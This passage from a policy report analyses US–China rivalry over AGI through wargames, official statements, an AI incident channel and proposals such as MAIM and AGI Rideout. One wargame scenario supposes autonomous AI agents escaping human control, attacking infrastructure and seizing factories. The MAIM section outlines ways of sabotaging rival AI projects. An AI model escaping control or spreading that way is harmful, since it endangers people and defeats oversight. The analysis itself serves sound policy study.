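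Players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. A player's view of that advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make relations with China less stable. Because everyone had the same briefing, these differences are some of the most direct evidence for Mueller's claim that leaders' beliefs about AGI may matter more than what it can do.

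"Aggressive" advice can include subsidies and export controls as well as sabotage, so it is not evidence that the players would have gone to war. The sessions also don't show that believing in a lasting first-mover advantage caused the advice. Someone who already distrusts China may be readier both to hold that belief and to favour tough measures, in which case correcting the belief might not change the advice. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the leader would stay ahead for a decade and others that rivals would catch up within months, then comparing their recommendations.

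Players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage. This was sensible, because much depends on that advantage in the race models. But the answer depends partly on how fast rivals could copy the system, which nobody would know in the first week. An agency under pressure to answer might well give the president a figure with more confidence than the evidence justified.

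### Robot Insurgency, as a player meets it

Suppose a retired diplomat plays the Secretary of State in one of the four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe. She learns that a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles. The intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world and do not know who is behind them. Possible responses include taking military action against any state that seems involved and shutting down digital systems in case AI agents are spreading through them.

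The diplomat's advice depends on who was responsible, because the United States can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help. Players thought that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should respond by pre-empting Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the United States might need a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent had escaped human control, the two countries would have to work together immediately to lock down their networks.

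Some measures make sense whoever is responsible for the attack. Players suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were less sure about a general shutdown, because they doubted that the government could carry one out and did not know which systems were most at risk.

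She also doesn't know whether another attack is coming. Players in all four sessions worried about this, and said the uncertainty would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones. However, they were responding to an attack that had already killed Americans, and a foreign AGI project that had not yet harmed anyone would be a weaker provocation.

A week later in the story, investigators confirm that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they do not communicate. If the diplomat recommended mobilising against China, she now needs help from a government the United States has just threatened.

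The value of waiting depends on whether good evidence will arrive soon, as in the earlier illustration of attacking now or waiting a year. In this exercise it arrives within a week, but the players don't know that when they first give advice. Waiting also gives the agents time to spread.

In the second turn, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Every group wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought a private channel to Beijing should exist before any such emergency. Players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the chaos. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed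 for the recovery.

The players mainly recommended building the ability to trace attacks and analyse unfamiliar AI models quickly, probably with help from AI companies, and preparing backup systems and a response plan. They also wanted communications that would still work if the agents had got into the telephone network.

Fifty people took part in the four sessions, including 17 current or former US officials. Eleven of those officials played in the last session, so the other three sessions were mostly discussions among analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Agreement among four groups is also weak evidence about what other groups would do. Even if only half of all such groups would ask for a channel to Beijing, there would be a 6 percent chance that all four would.

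The agreement on working with China probably arose largely because the dangerous AI in the scenario has no owner and threatens everyone. In Two Moonshots, China and an American company each hope to own the AGI, and players disagreed about whether to seek an understanding or try to pull ahead. A government willing to join China against a runaway AI might still try to stop China from building one that worked.

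### Viral Uplift

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

This is close to the danger that worries Fearon most, that people without expertise will gain weapons of mass destruction. The players' advice depended on whether they thought AI made biological weapons somewhat easier to produce or changed the threat altogether. It also depended on whether they thought it better to restrict AI models or to go after the people likely to misuse them, and on what they thought would deter an enemy or provoke escalation. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning,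 which would also help in a natural pandemic. As in Robot Insurgency, players who could not settle what they were facing found some common ground in measures that would be useful either way.

### Intelligence Rising and the rival's side of the table

Everyone in the Robot Insurgency sessions is on the American side, whereas Intelligence Rising usually has four teams, which play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep some of these decisions secret. The facilitator then works out the results using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power.

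Research advances through several levels towards "radically transformative AI", the game's term for AI, including AGI, whose effects on society would rival those of farming or the steam engine. When a team deploys such a system, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. In a typical example, China and Tencent learn from published research or by hacking that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI, and launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal the result. Here, better information about the rival leads to the attack. This resembles Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, in which a state doesn't attack until it thinks its rival is about to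 succeed.

Agreements were hard to keep. Most games involved deception, such as a company signing a treaty to hold back research until the safety work was done and then continuing it in secret. Talks near the end of a game usually failed, and hurried agreements often broke down into cyber or military conflict in the last few minutes. Players did best when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification. The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race if an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

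Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI on the final turn, so no team had a monopoly. This is only weak evidence against the fear of a single winner, because facilitators sometimes introduced a breakthrough themselves and made it available to everyone.

The timing of the attacks makes them hard to interpret. A player who starts a war five minutes before the game ends never has to live through it. Fear of later punishment can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' repeated model, but that fear disappears when everyone knows the game is about to end. Intelligence Rising has outcomes in which every team loses, so attacking carries some risk, though much less than it would for a real government.

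Other findings come partly from the game's rules. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, and then observed that governments were usually too slow. They also laid out the route to radically transformative AI in advance. Real leaders do not know whether such a route exists or how long it is, which might make them slower to attack than the players were.

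The evidence is mostly the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game. They completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they acknowledge that their own views and their habit of comparing notes may have influenced the results. "Quite a few" therefore can't be turned into a rate of attack, even within the game. At least 39 games included someone who worked on AI or AI policy or was training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be unusually concerned about AI risk. Only seven games took place in the United States, and 21 took place in Britain.

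### Who can play Beijing

Even skilled players may portray a foreign government badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to one of the other. Portraying the Chinese leadership must be harder. Realism also seems to affect whether a race leads to war or peace, because races ended in negotiations more often when players portrayed the two countries' leaders realistically.

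The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried a different solution on 21 July 2026. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which members of two House of Representatives committees played the US government and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in summer 2027 and concerned AI and cyberattacks, not the arrival of AGI.

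Organisers can run an AI opponent many times against different groups, and it may know more about Chinese operations than an American volunteer would. But a list of documented operations includes only those that China carried out and somebody detected, not those its leaders considered and rejected. An agent that learned mainly from such a list might be too quick to attack, and legislators who played against it might then overestimate Chinese aggression.

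Governments outside the two leading countries have also begun to hold exercises. In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Participants came from government, universities and business. CIGI describes the exercise in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

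### Facts that the organisers choose

In RAND's sessions, the organisers decide in advance how the crisis will develop. In Robot Insurgency, players hear the same news in the second turn whether they recommended threatening China or telephoning Beijing in the first. They do not learn whether the threat would have started a war or whether anyone would have answered the call. The historical cases suggest that leaders' expected losses strongly influence whether they attack, and a scripted exercise is poorly suited to testing that influence.

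The facts that organisers choose for a scenario also shape the advice players give. A Chinese programme with a ten-year deadline would probably have alarmed the players in Two Moonshots much less than one with a 12-month deadline. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers deliberately emphasised the loss of control over AI. They also withheld the attacker's identity, and players unsurprisingly wanted better ways to identify attackers.

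RAND's analysts use the exercises to look for capabilities and plans that the government lacks, and they also list needs that the discussion only implied. Their lists are a reasonable guide to what might be useful in a crisis, but they do not show that players considered the cost of each item or would have chosen it over something else.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat Robot Insurgency with some of the facts changed. In some sessions, players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the country's infrastructure might be better protected. If the groups in those sessions were less inclined to mobilise against China than the first four, that would be better evidence about the effect of uncertainty than the sessions so far have provided. It would still come from Americans guessing how China would respond.

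## What governments have said and done

The American and Chinese governments have already made statements about advanced AI, funded it and negotiated over it, whereas players in an exercise have to guess what governments would do about AGI. If leaders believed that AGI was close and would decide which country dominated the world, they would probably spend heavily on building it, keep the means of building it from their rival, and plan ways to stop the rival by force. Both governments back AI heavily, and the United States limits which chips China can buy, but a government might do the same if it thought AI was merely important.

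### The American position

The most direct official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Rendall and colleagues report that it recommended the government create "a Manhattan Project-like program" for this purpose. The commission meant AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than to most definitions of AGI. It set no deadline. The Manhattan Project is an awkward model because the United States began it partly for fear of a German bomb, and Germany was never close to building one.

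In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration described a race for global dominance in AI. It expected the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem includes chips, data centres, models and the software that customers build on them, so the race is at least as much for customers as for a breakthrough. The race has no obvious end, and the plan gives no date for AGI.

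The Pentagon has also put speed first. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy stating that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won’t Be Won by the Best Model*. Trading care for speed in this way is the kind of choice that creates danger in the race models. But the strategy is about adopting AI quickly for military use, which would matter even if AGI were never developed.

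President Trump's statements come closer to describing a decisive prize. In September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. The slogan leaves open what winning would mean and when it would happen. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had named a Chinese lead as the biggest AI risk to the United States (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

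Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had also said in May that he did not think the two countries would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. If he meant it, the American government's willingness to talk depends on who it believes is ahead. A Chinese breakthrough, or a convincing rumour of one, could then end the talks when both sides needed them most.

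The Trump administration now calls AI in general "superintelligence", or SI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence", by which he means AI, not a machine far beyond human ability. Foreign officials who took the word literally would be badly misled. After a few years of this usage, they might also overlook a real announcement that such a machine had been built.

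Some American officials seem to have believed that AGI was near and would be decisive. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how senior members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT's release. Many people in policy circles came to think that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance, so the United States had to do everything it could to stop China from getting there first. Burdette and Demelash found that beliefs much like these create the greatest pressure for a preventive attack, yet the Biden administration tightened controls on chip exports instead of using force. This is some evidence that such beliefs are not enough to cause an attack, but the United States was ahead at the time and had little need for one.

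### The Chinese position

Chinese leaders have said less about AGI, and their wording is harder to interpret. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top bodies, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of request. China's national AI plan of 2017 aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely people and firms should use AI by 2027 and 2030. Neither plan gives a date for AGI.

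*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes China's approach as a messy mix that is still developing. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing's AI policy. But it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and he thinks it might never do so.

The spending figures can be interpreted in more than one way. China created an $8 billion national AI investment fund in 2025 and followed it in 2026 with a $295 billion plan for AI infrastructure, according to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*. That is a big increase, but less than half of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, a figure that Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology, gave a House committee. He said Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest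 over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft, by comparison, spent about $80 billion in 2025.

This gap is evidence against a Chinese race to AGI only if China could have spent more and chose not to. Chan says that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, are short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. A government desperate to reach AGI but unable to get the chips would therefore spend much like one that mainly wanted AI in its factories. Some Chinese companies do have the ambition. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence.

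Chip purchases are slightly better evidence for choosing between the two readings. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced processor that Chinese buyers can get under American licence. In November 2026 Bessent said that the Chinese had ordered few H200s while they tried to build up a domestic chip industry, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that expected AGI within three years would probably have told its companies to buy every H200 on offer, whereas one that expected a long competition would care more about having suppliers that Washington could not cut off. The small orders therefore support Rendall and colleagues, who doubt that China is racing, though the evidence comes from an American official with a policy to defend.

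### What leaders may privately believe

The same test gives a mixed result for the United States. The administration lets China, its main rival, buy H200s, which it would be unlikely to do if it were convinced that AGI was near and decisive. Yet it announced new limits on China's access to AI technology days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, and the Commerce Department has moved to stop Chinese organisations from renting advanced processors in data centres abroad. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero attributes the latest limits to divisions within the administration. If she is right, American policy is partly a compromise between officials who disagree about China, and may not reflect any single belief about AGI.

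Public statements are weaker evidence than purchases, because leaders choose their words for effect. Trump has reason to tell voters and investors that America is winning, whatever his intelligence agencies think. Xi's calls for safeguards may express real worry, but China is behind and would also gain from anything that slowed the United States. Silence is hard to interpret too, because a government that had never considered AGI would say nothing, but so might one that thought it was two years off and didn't want to alarm its rival.

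Outsiders would learn more from an act that would waste money if AGI were far away. Moving a large data centre underground no longer looks like such an act, because its owner now has a more ordinary reason to do it.

### Data centres as targets

According to press reports, Iranian strikes hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during a conflict between Iran and the United States. The strikes appear to have been wartime bombing of an enemy's commercial property, not an attempt to stop a rival from reaching AGI. In that respect they resemble most of the attacks on nuclear facilities that Fuhrmann counted.

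The strikes could still make an AGI race harder to interpret. Any company with a large data centre now has reason to protect it from missiles, and a rival could mistake that work for preparation to finish an AGI project where it couldn't be attacked. The strikes also hit American property outside the United States. American companies own data centres in many countries, and Chinese organisations rent computing power abroad. A government that would never bomb its rival's homeland might consider bombing a data centre in a third country a much smaller step, even if the rival might see it as equally serious.

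### American options if China came first

In his CNAS report on AGI, Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. American companies lead China's by some months in frontier models, but Stokes thinks a surprise breakthrough could put China in front, and he points to its progress in robotics.

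In that case, Stokes writes, the American government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes might come before China had AGI. Officials would have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. In early September 2026 he also urged the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such action.

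He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI. He thinks China's alleged theft of American technology justifies this legally and morally, though he concedes that American intelligence agencies have not concentrated on technological secrets for decades. Theft would leave China with its AGI, so it would not help a president who feared what China might do with it in the next month. But it would probably carry a much lower risk of war than bombing, and it might be enough if the advantages of AGI took years to develop.

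Stokes himself gives reasons to expect such a delay. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence, and that this might not always work. The longer this took, the less harm China would do by getting AGI first and the more time the United States would have to catch up. Harm would therefore have to be more likely before an attack became worthwhile. The argument for strikes is strongest if AGI quickly produces decisive weapons, but Washington would then also have the least time to gather evidence.

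That evidence might never be clear. Stokes acknowledges that his phases could blur together if AGI emerged gradually or out of sight. A president might then order a strike on a project that was years from success, or on one that had already succeeded and stored copies of its model elsewhere. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, says bombing Chinese data centres over how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness", since it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

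Stokes worked in the Obama White House but now writes for a think tank, and his report is not American policy. Armed forces plan for many contingencies in secret, so the lack of an official statement about strikes is weak evidence that no such plans exist. Chinese officials can read the report too, and they also have to guess whether there are such plans.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

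Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the United States and China alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during their latest trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

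Xi was in Washington by then on a state visit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) describes him urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. By the end of the visit they had agreed on the incident channel and a continuing dialogue. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the state news agency Xinhua, gives China's account. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) give the White House's version. Bessent added to the White House's version in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) covers.

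| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Xinhua's bulletin uses only "artificial intelligence" |
| Purpose | To guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A direct channel for alerts about serious incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |
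| Next meeting | By November | The "next round" in November, after a first in September |

The two accounts agree on substance, but their different names could still cause trouble. If an American official warned of "a serious SI incident", a Chinese counterpart would need to know whether this meant a faulty chatbot or a machine that humans could no longer control.

A warning channel could help a government work out who was behind a cyberattack, which the players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise could not do. But a state that had attacked deliberately could use the same channel to blame a runaway model, so a message alone would be weak evidence. It would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim noticed anything or came with records the victim's investigators could check. The sender would also have to admit that one of its own laboratories had lost control of a system, which neither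 government would want to do.

The two governments have not explained how the channel would work. Their public statements leave out who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The talks take place within the framework for trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, chaired the September session, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Both are senior enough to reach their presidents quickly, but neither runs the armed forces or intelligence agencies that would have to judge whether a break-in was an accident or an attack.

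Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could make both countries' AI safer without revealing how capable either side's best models are. Keeping those capabilities secret would avoid alarming a country that was behind, but it would also leave each government uncertain how close the other was to AGI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

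According to VOA, no written statement released after the meeting included the understanding that Bessent described. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer understanding would cover far more decisions, but TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored.

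A commander who approved every machine recommendation within two seconds could also count as "involved" in each decision without really making it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. He added that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. An army with that aim has a reason to keep human review short, and a rival that cannot see how short may shorten its own.

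The two sides still planned to hold the dialogue promised for November in addition to the Shenzhen summit, and UDN reported that they had settled on the 27th. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese financial publication Caixin, still described the next dialogue as due that month. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place.

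## Proposals for keeping the peace under uncertainty

The alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would come into use only after something had gone wrong. Researchers have proposed more ambitious ways to keep a race for AGI from ending in war. These range from threatening to wreck a rival's project to promising never to exploit one's own. Each proposal requires governments to know certain things about each other, and each rests on a guess about how soon AGI will come and how much power it will bring. Nobody can check these guesses in time, so a government also has to consider how much harm a wrong guess would cause.

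### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they think it already describes relations between the great powers. A state that builds superintelligence could lose control of it, endangering every other state, or keep control and dominate them. Its rivals have reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expects this has little reason to begin.

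States would watch for projects that could produce a sudden leap in ability. An example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year.

Spies would gather the first evidence about rival AI projects. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, to get into most AI companies. States could then use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might one day inspect a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, which would protect the owner's other secrets.

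Under MAIM, a project becomes a target once any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk; there is no fixed trigger. The rival would begin with covert sabotage, for example by bribing an employee to corrupt the training data so that the finished model performed poorly. Training runs often go wrong without interference, which would help hide the sabotage. If that failed, the rival could openly hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

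Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep attacks on AI projects limited. States should make public the steps by which they would escalate such attacks, so that nobody mistakes the hacking of a data centre for the start of a general war. They should build large data centres far from cities and use inspections to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They should also agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. While it lasted, a state that wanted more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because openness would make sabotage less likely.

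### Detection, thresholds and escalation

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Mazarr restates their main objections to MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Supporters can reply that the lower rungs of the ladder are not acts of war and that inspections would improve the evidence. But better access would not remove the doubt, because even the evaluators' own results can be inconclusive, as METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

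The critics also see no obvious threshold for an attack. If a state published its escalation ladder, a rival would know what sabotage would look like, but not which behaviour would provoke it. States could agree to forbid fully automated AI research, but they would then have to decide how much automation was too much, when AI engineers already rely heavily on coding agents. A government that does not know where the line is may cross it unintentionally, as in Fearon's model of a state that seizes more than its rival will tolerate.

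Critics of MAIM worry most about escalation, through what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War each side had a second-strike capability, so each could wait when an alarm might be false. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its chance to attack. A project that finished before anyone attacked it might even give its owner the means to block the attack, so states have a reason to work quickly and secretly. The threat of retaliation in kind would not deter much either. A state that was losing the race might gladly give up its own project to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen.

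Covert sabotage can also be hard to identify. If training runs fail unpredictably, a company may overlook a real attack or blame a foreign government for an ordinary fault. A company that doesn't notice an attack won't take it as a warning to stop.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since defended MAIM, claiming that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest 2026, *Demonstrating Restraint*). If that is true, governments will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, and rules agreed in advance could make the sabotage less dangerous. This is a fair argument for having rules but a weaker one for relying on sabotage to keep the peace, because frightened governments do not always attack. The United States, for example, let both the Soviet Union and China build nuclear weapons.

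MAIM makes sense if one project could suddenly gain dominance over all its rivals. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and faster in some fields than in others. If he is right, states that followed MAIM would risk war to stop projects that could not have dominated anyone.

### Protect, threaten, reassure

In his essay in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into three approaches: "protect and preempt", "threaten and respond" and "reassure and reward".

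Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. A state can intercept missiles, hide its facilities, strengthen its software or keep spare capacity, perhaps in allied countries. It can do all this without knowing what its rival believes about AGI. But it has to pay for protection in advance, and the attacker will look for whatever it left unprotected. A low chance of success also does little to deter an attack that costs almost nothing. If each attempt to hack a laboratory had a 1 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The "preempt" part of this approach means destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

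Threats of retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States and China already have the forces to carry them out. Their nuclear weapons probably discourage a large attack on either country's data centres, but hardly anyone would believe a threat to use them over a few corrupted files. A government can make a smaller threat more believable by saying exactly what would provoke it, though that also tells the rival how far it may safely go. Another method is to put data centres near civilians, so that an attack seems more likely to bring retaliation. This makes deterrence less likely to fail, but more people would die if it did. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, to limit the harm if deterrence fails.

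Reassurance gives the rival more reason not to attack. It could include joint research, exchanges of technology, or benefits that continue only while both sides behave well. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He expects this approach to work better, for now, with other countries than between the United States and China.

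A state cannot fully pursue all three approaches. Openness reassures a rival but also shows it which targets to attack, and the forces that make a threat believable can look like preparation for an attack. Mueller therefore favors measures that serve one approach without undermining the others, such as spare capacity and the ability to trace a covert attack to its source.

### Riding out the arrival of AGI

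*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a strategy based mainly on protection. The United States would make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy draws on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

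Governments would need to know much less under AGI Rideout than under MAIM. American leaders would not have to judge how close China was to AGI, because they would be preparing to survive China's success. They would need to notice new Chinese weapons soon enough to counter them, which is still difficult but leaves more room for error.

The strategy of riding out AGI is weakest if AGI leads to superintelligence within weeks. Designing and producing a countermeasure takes time, and a rival might have moved on to its next weapon before the first countermeasure was ready. Spare data centres would not help against an enemy that could disable all of them. In that case, the country's safety would depend on whether its nuclear forces survived. Fearon gives good reasons to think they would, and the case for the strategy is stronger if he is right.

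Mazarr proposes a similar approach called "Resilient Equilibrium". It centres on resilience but also calls for better intelligence on foreign AI and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. The United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and that a single dramatic threshold on the way to superintelligence could upset the arrangement.

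Resilience to accidents may also make coming first less valuable. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become a normal part of life, so a country's gains from AI will depend on how well it copes with them. Suppose a leading country gains 10 units a year from advanced AI but loses 4 to accidents. A follower starts two years later, gains 9 units a year and loses 1. The follower catches up eight years after the leader began. In the race models, a better result for the runner-up reduces the temptation to cut corners. But Jackson is describing benefits that build up over years, which would not help a follower if the leader's AI could disarm it before it caught up.

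### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

Protection does not assure a rival of its own safety. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. They call such use "trampling". They argue that governments should weigh restraint against other policies, but do not claim that it is the best one.

A promise of restraint faces an extreme form of the commitment problem. Delaney raised the difficulty that a dominant state need not fear punishment, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift problem". There is also a "type shift problem", because elections may replace American leaders or power may change them.

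States usually prove their intentions by making a sacrifice that a less sincere state would refuse to make. Sacrifices made in advance fail here, because a government that hoped to dominate its rivals later would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping them calm now, and would willingly make the same sacrifice. With a public promise, a government suffers only if it breaks its word. But American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a dominant country might not care what others thought of it. Patell and Guest see more hope in escrow, in which the United States would hand over valuable assets and get them back only if it kept its word, though the assets would have to be worth more to it than domination.

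The most ambitious proposal is to make trampling impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse anything reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that the refusals were real. Even a system that would never plan an attack might make a scientific discovery that led to a weapon, or help to build a successor without the same restriction.

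Uncertainty makes a rival easier to reassure, because the rival does not need complete confidence in the other side's restraint. Suppose China's leaders see a 50 percent chance that AI could give any country a decisive advantage, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain that advantage if it is possible, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then use it against them. Multiplied together, these make a 15 percent chance of disaster. If China's leaders would attack only when the chance of disaster was above 10 percent, American restraint would need to lower the 60 percent estimate to 40 percent. If they were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, American restraint would need to lower it to 10 percent.

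Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers saw the AI company DeepMind's successes as part of American state power. The American government may therefore have to answer for the intentions of companies it does not control. Developers could partly address this by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that state how they want their AI to behave. This would be only a weak signal, because a later government could press a company to change the document.

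### Where arms control fails

Governments have often limited dangerous technologies by treaty. Vaynman and Volpe argue that such treaties work when inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones without learning much else. Nuclear power meets both conditions fairly well, because an inspector at a reactor learns whether someone is diverting fuel but almost nothing about the country's army. AI meets neither condition, because the same software could plan deliveries or coordinate a swarm of drones, and an inspector would have to see code and data that revealed military weaknesses and trade secrets to find out which. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

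One proposal is to give up limiting AI itself and concentrate on keeping AI-enabled weapons distinguishable from civilian machines. A cargo ship that steers itself, for instance, could carry missiles without looking any different. Policy can sometimes make weapons easier to distinguish. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s their armed forces had put the missiles in hardened underground silos, while their space agencies kept launching rockets from above ground, so outsiders could easily tell the two apart.

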